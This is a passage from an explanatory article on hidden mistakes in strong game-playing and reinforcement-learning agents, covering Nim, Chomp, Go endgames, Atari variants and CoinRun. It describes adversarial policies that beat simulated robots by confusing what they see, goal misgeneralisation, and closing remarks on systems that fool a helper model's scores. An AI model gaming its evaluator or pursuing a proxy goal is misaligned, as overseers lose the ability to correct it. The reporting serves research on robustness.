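In some games smaller than Go, researchers can use an oracle to count a program's mistakes directly, including ones that no opponent has exploited. They can also try to fix those mistakes by training the program on the correct moves, which isn't possible for Go as a whole.

### Nim and parity

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. A player may take any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

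A short calculation shows who should win. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another, their nim-sum has a 1 under each column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 under each column with an even number. This operation is called exclusive-or. If the nim-sum is 0, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making the nim-sum 0.

| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
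| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| Nim-sum | 010, or 2 |

With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, so the winning move must change that column and no other. Only reducing the heap of 3 (011) to 1 (001) does this. Any reply makes the nim-sum nonzero again, so the first player can keep returning it to 0 until the counters run out.

The rule depends on parity, whether a number is odd or even. In chess, seeing half the board often gives a fair idea of who is winning. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, point out that in Nim, hiding even a small part of the position can make the rest useless for predicting the winner. A network that uses most of the heaps may therefore predict no better than one that ignores them all. This leaves no way to learn the full rule gradually.

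Self-play makes parity even harder to learn because the results are unreliable. In a simplified model from Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, each move has a probability ε of reversing who should win. After L moves, the result matches the true value of the starting position with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ᴸ

If ε is 10%, the result of a 16-move game is right only 51.4% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

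### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it plays correctly in every position that can arise. KataGo is not even a champion by this definition, because the ring adversaries beat it from an empty board.

A program can be a champion without being an expert. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2, and after that every move removes one counter, so neither player can make a mistake. A champion only needs to memorise the opening move, while an expert also has to know what to do when the heap of 2 remains beside any number of single counters, which depends on whether that number is odd or even.

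Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy about who should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Above 60% |
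| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

In Nim with seven heaps, the value network predicted the winner no better than chance, and the policy's top-ranked move was hardly better than a random one. Yet the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. Riis describes such programs as "becoming competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions" in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026).

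Extra search did not always help, even in the smallest game. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move reduces the 9 to 2. The policy gave a 97.4% probability to reducing it to 1, which loses. Of 4.2 million simulations, only about nine went to the winning move. The whole game has 3,840 positions, so an exhaustive search would have solved it almost immediately. In a six-heap position where the policy gave its wrong choice a lower probability, 47.4%, the search found the winning move within 65,536 simulations.

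In the first of two control experiments, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables that store a separate answer for each position. In five-heap Nim, the tables' policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the network's policy. Self-play had therefore produced useful targets, but the network had failed to learn the policy from them. The value table did about as well as the value network, so the network's main weakness in this small game was choosing moves.

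In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds. This shows that the training program worked, but the modified game is too easy for this result to show that parity was the only difficulty in the original.

Zhou and Riis acknowledge that their experiments do not prove that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim. Their network processed the heaps in sequence, although the order does not affect the game. Another design might do better.

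### Giving the network past positions

Riis uses a theorem about computer circuits to explain why some networks cannot learn Nim in general. As the number of inputs grows, a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed range of weights can compute their parity only if its size grows faster than any polynomial. A network that grows more slowly therefore cannot play every position correctly once there are enough heaps. The theorem does not establish how many heaps a particular network can handle, and some common components of real networks do not meet its assumptions.

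As a remedy, Riis proposes giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. If the nim-sum was 0 before the opponent moved, the network can find a winning reply from the heap that changed, without calculating the parity of all the heaps.

In the earlier example, the heaps are 1, 4 and 5 after the winning move. Suppose the opponent reduces the 5 to 3. The exclusive-or of 5 and 3 is 6, so the reply must change a heap whose old and new sizes also have an exclusive-or of 6. Reducing the 4 to 2 does this and leaves heaps of 1, 2 and 3, which have a nim-sum of 0.

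Riis tested the idea with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters and a million training examples, each labelled with all the winning moves. A network that received only the current position chose a winning move 7.9% of the time, about as often as a player making random legal moves. A network of the same design that also received the previous position did so 99.998% of the time.

The first network failed even though it had learned from perfect labels, so unreliable self-play results were not the only obstacle. But the second network had an easier task than playing Nim from any position. In every example, the nim-sum had been 0 before the opponent moved, so the network learned to keep a winning position but not to find one. It also learned from a perfect teacher, and Riis leaves open whether self-play would discover the same rule.

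Riis also shows why playing out many games may not make up for the missing rule. If both players always remove one counter, the result depends only on whether the total number of counters is odd. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the total is 12, so the second player takes the last counter every time the game is played out this way, even though the first player can force a win. For heaps of up to 15, four different playout policies are enough to recover the whole nim-sum. A network trained to imitate four such policies classified all 2,000 test positions correctly, while one policy alone got 76.8% right. Riis designed the policies by hand, so this experiment does not show that self-play would find them.

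### Correct moves in Chomp and Connect Four

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested past positions and correct moves as remedies within self-play. They used Connect Four and Chomp, a game played on a rectangular grid. In Chomp, a player picks a square and removes it along with every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. The player who has to take the poisoned top-left square loses.

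Chomp, like Nim, is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. The oracle gives each position a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. The poisoned square alone has Grundy number 0, a row of two squares has 1, and a row of three has 2. A position with Grundy number 0 is lost for the player to move, so a winning move leaves the opponent in such a position.

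Plain AlphaZero made no mistakes in sample games on square boards, which have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, leaving a row and a column of equal length, and then answers each move in one with the same move in the other. This strategy no longer works if the board has an extra column.

The main experiments used 9x10 and 10x11 Chomp boards and standard Connect Four. Kong and colleagues compared three methods:

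- Plain AlphaZero received only the current position in Chomp and learned from ordinary self-play.
- The multi-frame version, which they tried only in Chomp, received the three most recent positions.
- The auxiliary-loss version learned from the oracle's best moves as well as from self-play.

The auxiliary-loss version trains on

L = L_policy + L_value + λ L_aux

The first two terms are AlphaZero's usual losses, and λ sets the weight of the third. L_aux is small when the policy gives high probabilities to the oracle's best moves. For a position with one winning move, the loss is about 3.0 if the policy gives that move a 5% probability and 0.1 if it gives 90%. The program still plays its own games and searches in the usual way, and it has no access to the oracle during the tests.

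Kong and colleagues trained each version three times and had the resulting programs play 60 full games against themselves. They counted a game as perfect if neither side made a mistake according to the oracle. They also tested the programs in positions reached by random legal moves.

| Game | Version | Perfect games | Correct moves in full games | Correct moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
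| Chomp 9x10 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9x10 | Multi-frame | 0 of 60 | 48.3% | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp 9x10 | Auxiliary loss | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10x11 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10x11 | Multi-frame | 0 of 60 | 46.3% | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp 10x11 | Auxiliary loss | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Plain | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | Auxiliary loss | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |

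Past positions did not help in Chomp. This is consistent with the Nim result, because a move in Nim changes one heap, while a move in Chomp can remove a large block and change the Grundy number in a way that follows no simple local rule.

The oracle's moves made a large difference in Chomp and a smaller one in Connect Four, where the first mistake came about four moves later on average. Kong and colleagues suggest that Connect Four is harder because many moves look reasonable and their consequences may appear only much later.

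The 60 games in each row come from only three training runs, so they aren't 60 independent tests. On both Chomp boards, the plain program's first move was wrong in every game, so the zeros could reflect three programs that had each learned a bad opening. Training was short, with 7,000 self-play games per run in Chomp and 14,000 in Connect Four, and longer training might have corrected some of the mistakes. The researchers measured agreement with the oracle, not strength against people or other programs, so these results don't show how a superhuman player would do.

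### Correct answers and unfamiliar positions

On the 10x11 board, the auxiliary-loss version played 60 perfect games but got 6 of 35 random positions wrong. The sample is small, so its true accuracy in such positions could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 92%, but it is very unlikely to be close to 100%.

They do not prove that it was a champion either. The program played every game against itself, and a different opponent might choose losing moves that lead to positions the program misjudges. The 10x11 board has only about 350,000 possible positions, and the oracle has to evaluate all of them to evaluate the starting board. Kong and colleagues could therefore have checked the program's reply to every possible line of play.

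Chance could easily explain why the 9x10 results seem to show the opposite pattern, with all 34 random positions correct but only 34 of 60 games perfect. A program that gets 94.8% of its moves right has about a one in six chance of getting 34 in a row right, and a perfect game also requires a long run of correct moves.

Supplying answers solves a different problem from supplying unusual positions. A seeded start gives the program a position without its answer. The auxiliary loss corrects the program's moves in positions it already reaches, but doesn't deliberately lead it to new ones. The 10x11 program had correct answers for the positions in its own games, and its remaining mistakes appeared when random moves led to other positions.

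The improvement in Chomp shows that the network could play much better than it had learned to from self-play alone. Self-play may have fallen short because it sometimes rewards a player for an opponent's mistakes. In the plain program's Connect Four games, the player to move went on to win from 117 of 814 positions (14%) that the oracle rated as lost. This happened in only 3% to 4% of the lost positions in its Chomp games, so it is a weaker explanation for Chomp, at least by the end of training.

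The most direct next experiment would combine the remedies by starting games from varied positions and using an oracle to label them. Go-Exploit's varied starts had already improved on AlphaZero in Connect Four, but Kong and colleagues did not compare their method with Go-Exploit. The combination might not be enough in every game, since in Nim with 20 heaps, the network that received only the current position failed even when trained on a million varied positions with perfect answers.

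### Strong programs against endgame solvers

Exact solutions also exist for some chess and Go endgames. A chess tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero on endgames with three and four pieces. According to a summary in *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025), more training and deeper search both helped a great deal. In some positions, though, a small search replaced the network's correct move with a wrong one. Some difficult five-piece endgames were far beyond even the strongest network with a deep search.

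Zhou and Riis also gave Leela a chess position built to work like a small game of Nim. The policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%, but the search corrected this almost immediately. But in a position from a real game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. A traditional chess search would usually find such a checkmate almost at once.

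Husna and Müller tested KataGo on Go endgames in which the remaining fights are independent of one another. An ordinary search has to consider many orders of moves across the whole board, but the exact solver they used analyses each fight separately and then combines the results. This lets it solve some endgames more than 60 moves long.

On 22 puzzles from a book by Berlekamp and Wolfe, where White can win by half a point, KataGo's strong network chose a winning move 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% with 100 visits. With 100 visits, it found a winning move in 98.3% of positions from the solver's own games, though many of these positions were easier and had several winning moves. A few mistakes add up over a whole endgame, and when KataGo played on from such positions against the solver, with 500 visits a move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games.

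More search sometimes made KataGo worse. As Husna and Müller raised the strong network's visits from 100 to 102,400, its success rate rose and then began to fall. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. It gave winning and losing moves similar chances of success, so its choice between them was partly luck. Extra visits did help on average against the strongest ring attacks, but only a little.

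Husna and Müller found that KataGo made mistakes in some simple endgames with long corridors of similar value, often preferring an easy capture worth slightly less than the best move. These mistakes are not necessarily capability gaps, because the researchers compared KataGo with a solver and not with weaker human players. Strong programs also made such errors before deep learning. When Romein and Bal solved the board game Awari in 2002, they found that two top programs, previously thought to be almost perfect, had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

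Husna and Müller did not train KataGo on their endgames. Their solver can generate more such positions and label them with correct moves, so researchers could train one copy of KataGo on the positions alone and another on the positions with the correct moves. They could then test both copies on endgames not used in training either one.

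## The same gaps in video games and simulated robots

Researchers use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, for video games and simulated robots as well as board games. Most of the resulting agents (programs that act in some environment) take each action straight from the network, with no tree search to catch its mistakes. Their failures resemble those in Go, and researchers have tried similar repairs.

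### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

Before anyone trained an adversary against KataGo, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks on simulated robots that play simple physical games such as sumo and penalty shootouts. The robots had learned by self-play against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers then stopped training each robot and trained an adversary against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many.

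In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the opponent's real position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical one. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but it got worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78%. So the adversary had been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner saw, rather than by getting in its way.

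Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games in the blocking game and in sumo, though they did much better in the penalty shootout. Most unfamiliar situations did not harm these runners and wrestlers, and it took training to find the ones that did. In sumo, where falling over loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It did much worse still when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, perhaps because it then had fewer joints to confuse the victim with.

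The researchers then retrained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate dropped to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the ordinary blocker, while one trained against both kept most of it, though the ordinary blocker's share of wins rose from just under half to 57%. New adversaries trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they also beat the original runner.

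This matches the pattern from Go, except that the new adversaries did have to touch the runner. They won by lying where it would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had removed the weakness to pure confusion, and they expected a larger version of the defence to do better. The experiment covered only one round of retraining in one game, so it is weak evidence either way.

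Most later work on robots has not tested retrained victims against a new attack. Czempin and Gleave describe a 2021 study by Guo and colleagues in which victims retrained against a strong attack also resisted weaker ones, but nobody attacked the retrained victims again. They also describe a 2020 experiment in which Vinitsky and colleagues trained a robot against a population of adversaries that disturbed its physics. The robot coped better with unfamiliar conditions than one trained on random disturbances, but the benefit of adding adversaries levelled off early. Such adversaries can disturb the robot only in limited ways, so there may be few distinct strategies for them to find.

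A weak adversary can also spoil training. According to *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid movement, an adversary whose reward is the opposite of the robot's may stop improving, and the robot then overfits to it. The paper's remedy is to reward the adversary separately for causing safety failures such as falls. Several adversaries in the nine-round Go experiment stalled in a similar way.

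### Atari games with one thing changed

Agents have beaten human scores on all the Atari games in the standard benchmark, but researchers usually train and test them on exactly the same game. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) changed running games by overwriting values in the console's memory. They trained agents on the original games with PPO, a widely used learning method, and let a few people practise those games too. The table gives average scores.

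| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, changed game | Agent trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
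| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stay still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

The Pong result arose because the agent had learned to follow the computer opponent's paddle. That paddle moves up and down with the ball, so its position indicates the ball's height. Maps of which parts of the screen affected the agent's decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent appeared to be playing properly.

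Few of these drops are capability gaps in the strict sense, where the agent is better than people on the original game and worse than them on the changed one. Only Freeway and Space Invaders fit that description, and the differences there are modest. In Pong, the agent fell from far above the human players to about their level, and in Boxing it still beat them. In the last four games, it scored below people even before the change.

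Training on the changed game mostly worked, but the agents were tested on the same change they had trained on, which is the first and easiest of the four tests. The two zeros are failures to explore. Removing the enemies made the game safer for people, who can walk to the end of the level, but it also removed what the agents could learn from. They never reached the end during training, so they never saw the reward for it.

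*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with stronger agents and about 130 people. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, 20 times as long as in the first study. Every type of agent lost a significant part of its score across the changed versions of 17 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep-learning agents, stayed above expert human level on average but lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Some changes were tiny. One moved the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one to three pixels, which players often fail to notice.

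The people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. Some of the rise could come from extra practice, since they always played the changed version last. Blüml and colleagues also picked changes on which most agents did badly and people seemed likely to do well. That is a fair way to show that such changes exist, but the agents' average drop is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a change picked at random.

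Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, have since rebuilt more than 45 of the games from scratch and tested agents on 15 of them. Performance again fell under most changes, including simplifications and graphics swaps that didn't affect gameplay. An agent can train on the rebuilt games for 100 million steps in under an hour on one GPU. The researchers suggest using this speed to train on many variants at once, but did not test whether this improves performance on unseen variants.

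*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) reports that agents trained on one variant of an Atari game often did better on others, especially after further training. But agents trained only on the default game had trouble when several changes were combined, because the changes interacted. The paper recommends training on several variants separately and reusing that knowledge on new ones.

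### Changing the input instead of the training

One recent repair used no variants at all. Many Atari agents receive a list of objects with their screen coordinates. To such an agent, a cauldron five pixels to the right of the player is a different input at every place on the screen, so it has to learn the same response again and again. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each object's position p with

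Δp = p − p_anchor

where the anchor is usually the player's own character. They treated velocities the same way. If the whole scene moves across the screen, every Δp stays the same, and so does the agent's choice.

Two otherwise identical transformer agents trained on 13 Atari games, one using screen coordinates and the other using relative coordinates. The typical score was 0.54 with screen coordinates and 1.10 with relative ones, where 1 is human level. On changed versions of the games that neither agent had seen, the agent using screen coordinates lost 30% of its score, while the one using relative coordinates lost 4%.

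This is a better result on unseen changes than any of the retraining experiments can show. The method works because the researchers knew in advance that where things happen on the screen should not matter, and they built that into the input. In a separate test game, the benefit depended on choosing an anchor that mattered to the agent's decisions. A comparable approach for Go would be an input or a network designed to count each of a ring's liberties only once, but that assumes double counting is the cause.

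### How many levels, and how varied

Some games can generate new levels automatically, which lets researchers measure how much variety an agent needs. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) found that training on generated levels helped agents in some games handle new levels from the same generator. Whether they could also handle levels designed by people depended heavily on the generator. Togelius, who was sceptical of generalisation in the chess experiment, was a co-author.

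*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, and measured this gap by training agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. With small training sets, the agents almost always did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Past a certain point, larger sets also improved scores on the training levels, probably because easier levels prepared the agents for harder ones. A later study, *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), also needed more than 10,000 levels for Procgen, but only about 1,000 for MiniGrid, a simpler set of grid puzzles.

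These counts apply to new levels from the same generator. Adding more training levels may not help at all if they all have something in common. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers moved the coin after training. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper calls it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

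In *CoinRun* (2023), training on 100,000 levels did not prevent this gap. The coin was at the end of every training level, and when it was moved in new levels, the agent collected it in 59.13% of them. That was only 3.63 points above a baseline, and the researchers thought the agent might have beaten the baseline by dodging monsters and lava rather than by heading for the coin.

A small amount of the right variety helped far more. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere, including the first 80%, where it had never appeared in training. Similarly, in the tic-tac-toe experiment, moving the brick between just two training squares helped with squares the agent had never practised. The coin result also suggests that the number of ring games KataGo played matters less than whether those games varied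 whatever its faulty rule depends on.

*PerturBot* (2026) describes a training method for robots that follow written instructions. It disturbs the training examples so that the robot cannot rely on one obvious cue. With this method, the robot's success rate on two-armed tasks rose by 2.7 points in tidy scenes and by 12.2 points in scenes with random clutter, lighting and textures that it had not seen in training. These robots learn largely from demonstrations, so the result is only loosely comparable to self-play.

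### Why average training can leave a rare mistake

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when this sort of error can survive training. In its example, a mouse in a maze is rewarded for reaching the cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for the cheese.

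For a policy π in a level θ, they define regret as the reward it misses compared with the best possible policy:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the average reward, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Tsai and colleagues used the same word for a program's prediction error.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one level in 1,000. A policy of always going to the corner then lowers average reward by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may well produce this policy. Domain randomisation, which draws training situations at random from a fixed range, has the same problem because it also optimises an average.

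The alternative is to let an adversary choose the levels where regret is highest. It would always put the cheese away from the corner, so the corner policy would always fail. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy can see the whole level and is within 0.01 of the best worst-case result, it misses at most 0.01 of the achievable reward on any mixture of levels from the chosen range. In their maze experiments, domain randomisation produced policies that pursued the wrong goal. Methods that searched for high-regret levels did so less often, but still sometimes failed.

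The proof assumes that the adversary can produce the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. A ring in Go meets both conditions, but nobody can calculate the regret in Go. Prediction error is a poor substitute because it can stay small when both players misjudge a ring. An adversary that keeps winning with rings reveals the regret without anyone having to know perfect play, so victim-play is a rough substitute for the proof's ideal adversary, though it takes a lot of compute.

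### The Generals.io agent

The newest superhuman agent of this kind plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two armies spread over a grid and each player sees only nearby squares. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained it for seven days on four GPUs (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). During training, it played only against its current self, with a reward for winning and no league of exploiters like AlphaStar's. It came first in ten weekly rankings in a row, won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

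Nobody reported training an adversary against this agent. Its public games are a somewhat better check than AlphaStar's anonymous ones, because the agent stayed the same for months, played under the same two account names and left public recordings. One top player played it 256 times and still lost about three-quarters of the games. After the main two-month test, the two leading players played it another 15 times and won three. These results give no sign that either had found a reliable trick by then. But they could have missed one, since people practised with KataGo for years without discovering that they could force a win using ring-shaped groups of stones.

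The new Generals.io agent may still be exploitable, because it learned from wins and losses alone, and an earlier agent trained that way became overly aggressive and exploitable. Straka and colleagues used far more training, and they play with an average of the network's recent versions, which they think should help it cope with a wider range of opponents. They found that averaging added 32 Elo by the end of training, but they did not measure whether it made the agent harder to exploit. The simulator is public, so others could test this by training an attack against the agent. The whole training run took 28 GPU-days, so an attack using 3% of that, the largest share that Gleave and colleagues used, would take about 20 hours on one GPU.

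### Three ways to read the results

The first reading is that the training data covers too few situations, and better data will fill the gaps. CoinRun is the strongest evidence for this. Varying the coin's position within a fifth of the level was enough to teach the agent a behavior that worked wherever the coin was, with no change to the agent's design. On this view, KataGo's developers have so far added many rings to its training data, but not enough different kinds.

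The difficulty is knowing what to vary in training. The CoinRun researchers knew that the coin was the goal and could move it. In Go, however, nine rounds of automated attacks on a program kept turning up new kinds of ring. A defender may be able to fix any gap that someone finds and still be unable to tell how many remain.

Others think the blind spots are learned shortcuts, and that each patch only narrows them. The Pong agent supports this view, because it had excellent scores while relying on the wrong cue. So does the success of relative coordinates, since changing the input helped where more play on the same games had not. The humanoid runners also support it, because they still lost to a new adversary after being fixed to withstand an earlier one.

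But following the paddle was a good strategy in the only version of Pong the agent had played. It could not have learned from its training that the ball was what mattered, and when researchers add that information to training, as in CoinRun, the agent can stop using the shortcut. The claim that every patch only narrows the problem is also based mostly on Go. Researchers repaired the robots once, and the attack that followed was of a different kind. Atari would be a good place to settle the matter. Researchers could train agents on many changes to a game, leave out one kind of change, and test whether the agents can handle it. This would take hours with the rebuilt games.

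A third group doubts that these findings have broad implications. In an online discussion of the ring attack, one commenter called it a curiosity that new training would almost certainly fix. Another applied the argument to AI systems that learn from a helper model's scores. If the system finds a way to fool the helper, the commenter argued, people notice, supply corrections and continue training. Weaknesses then make training less efficient, and developers already have plenty of commercial reasons to improve efficiency. The Go results give this view some support. KataGo soon learned to stop the continuous adversary's rings once Wu had examples of them, and it remained far stronger than any person throughout.

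One of the researchers behind the attack largely accepted the argument for cases where people can recognise the mistake. At worst, he thought, training would replace one exploit with another and produce a system that was useless but probably not dangerous. His first reservation was that the number of corrections might grow so fast with the difficulty of the task that "inefficient" would be too mild a word. His second was that the method fails when the work is too complicated for people to judge, because nobody can then correct the mistakes. In Go, the rules determine the winner of every game, so a successful attack at least cannot go unnoticed.
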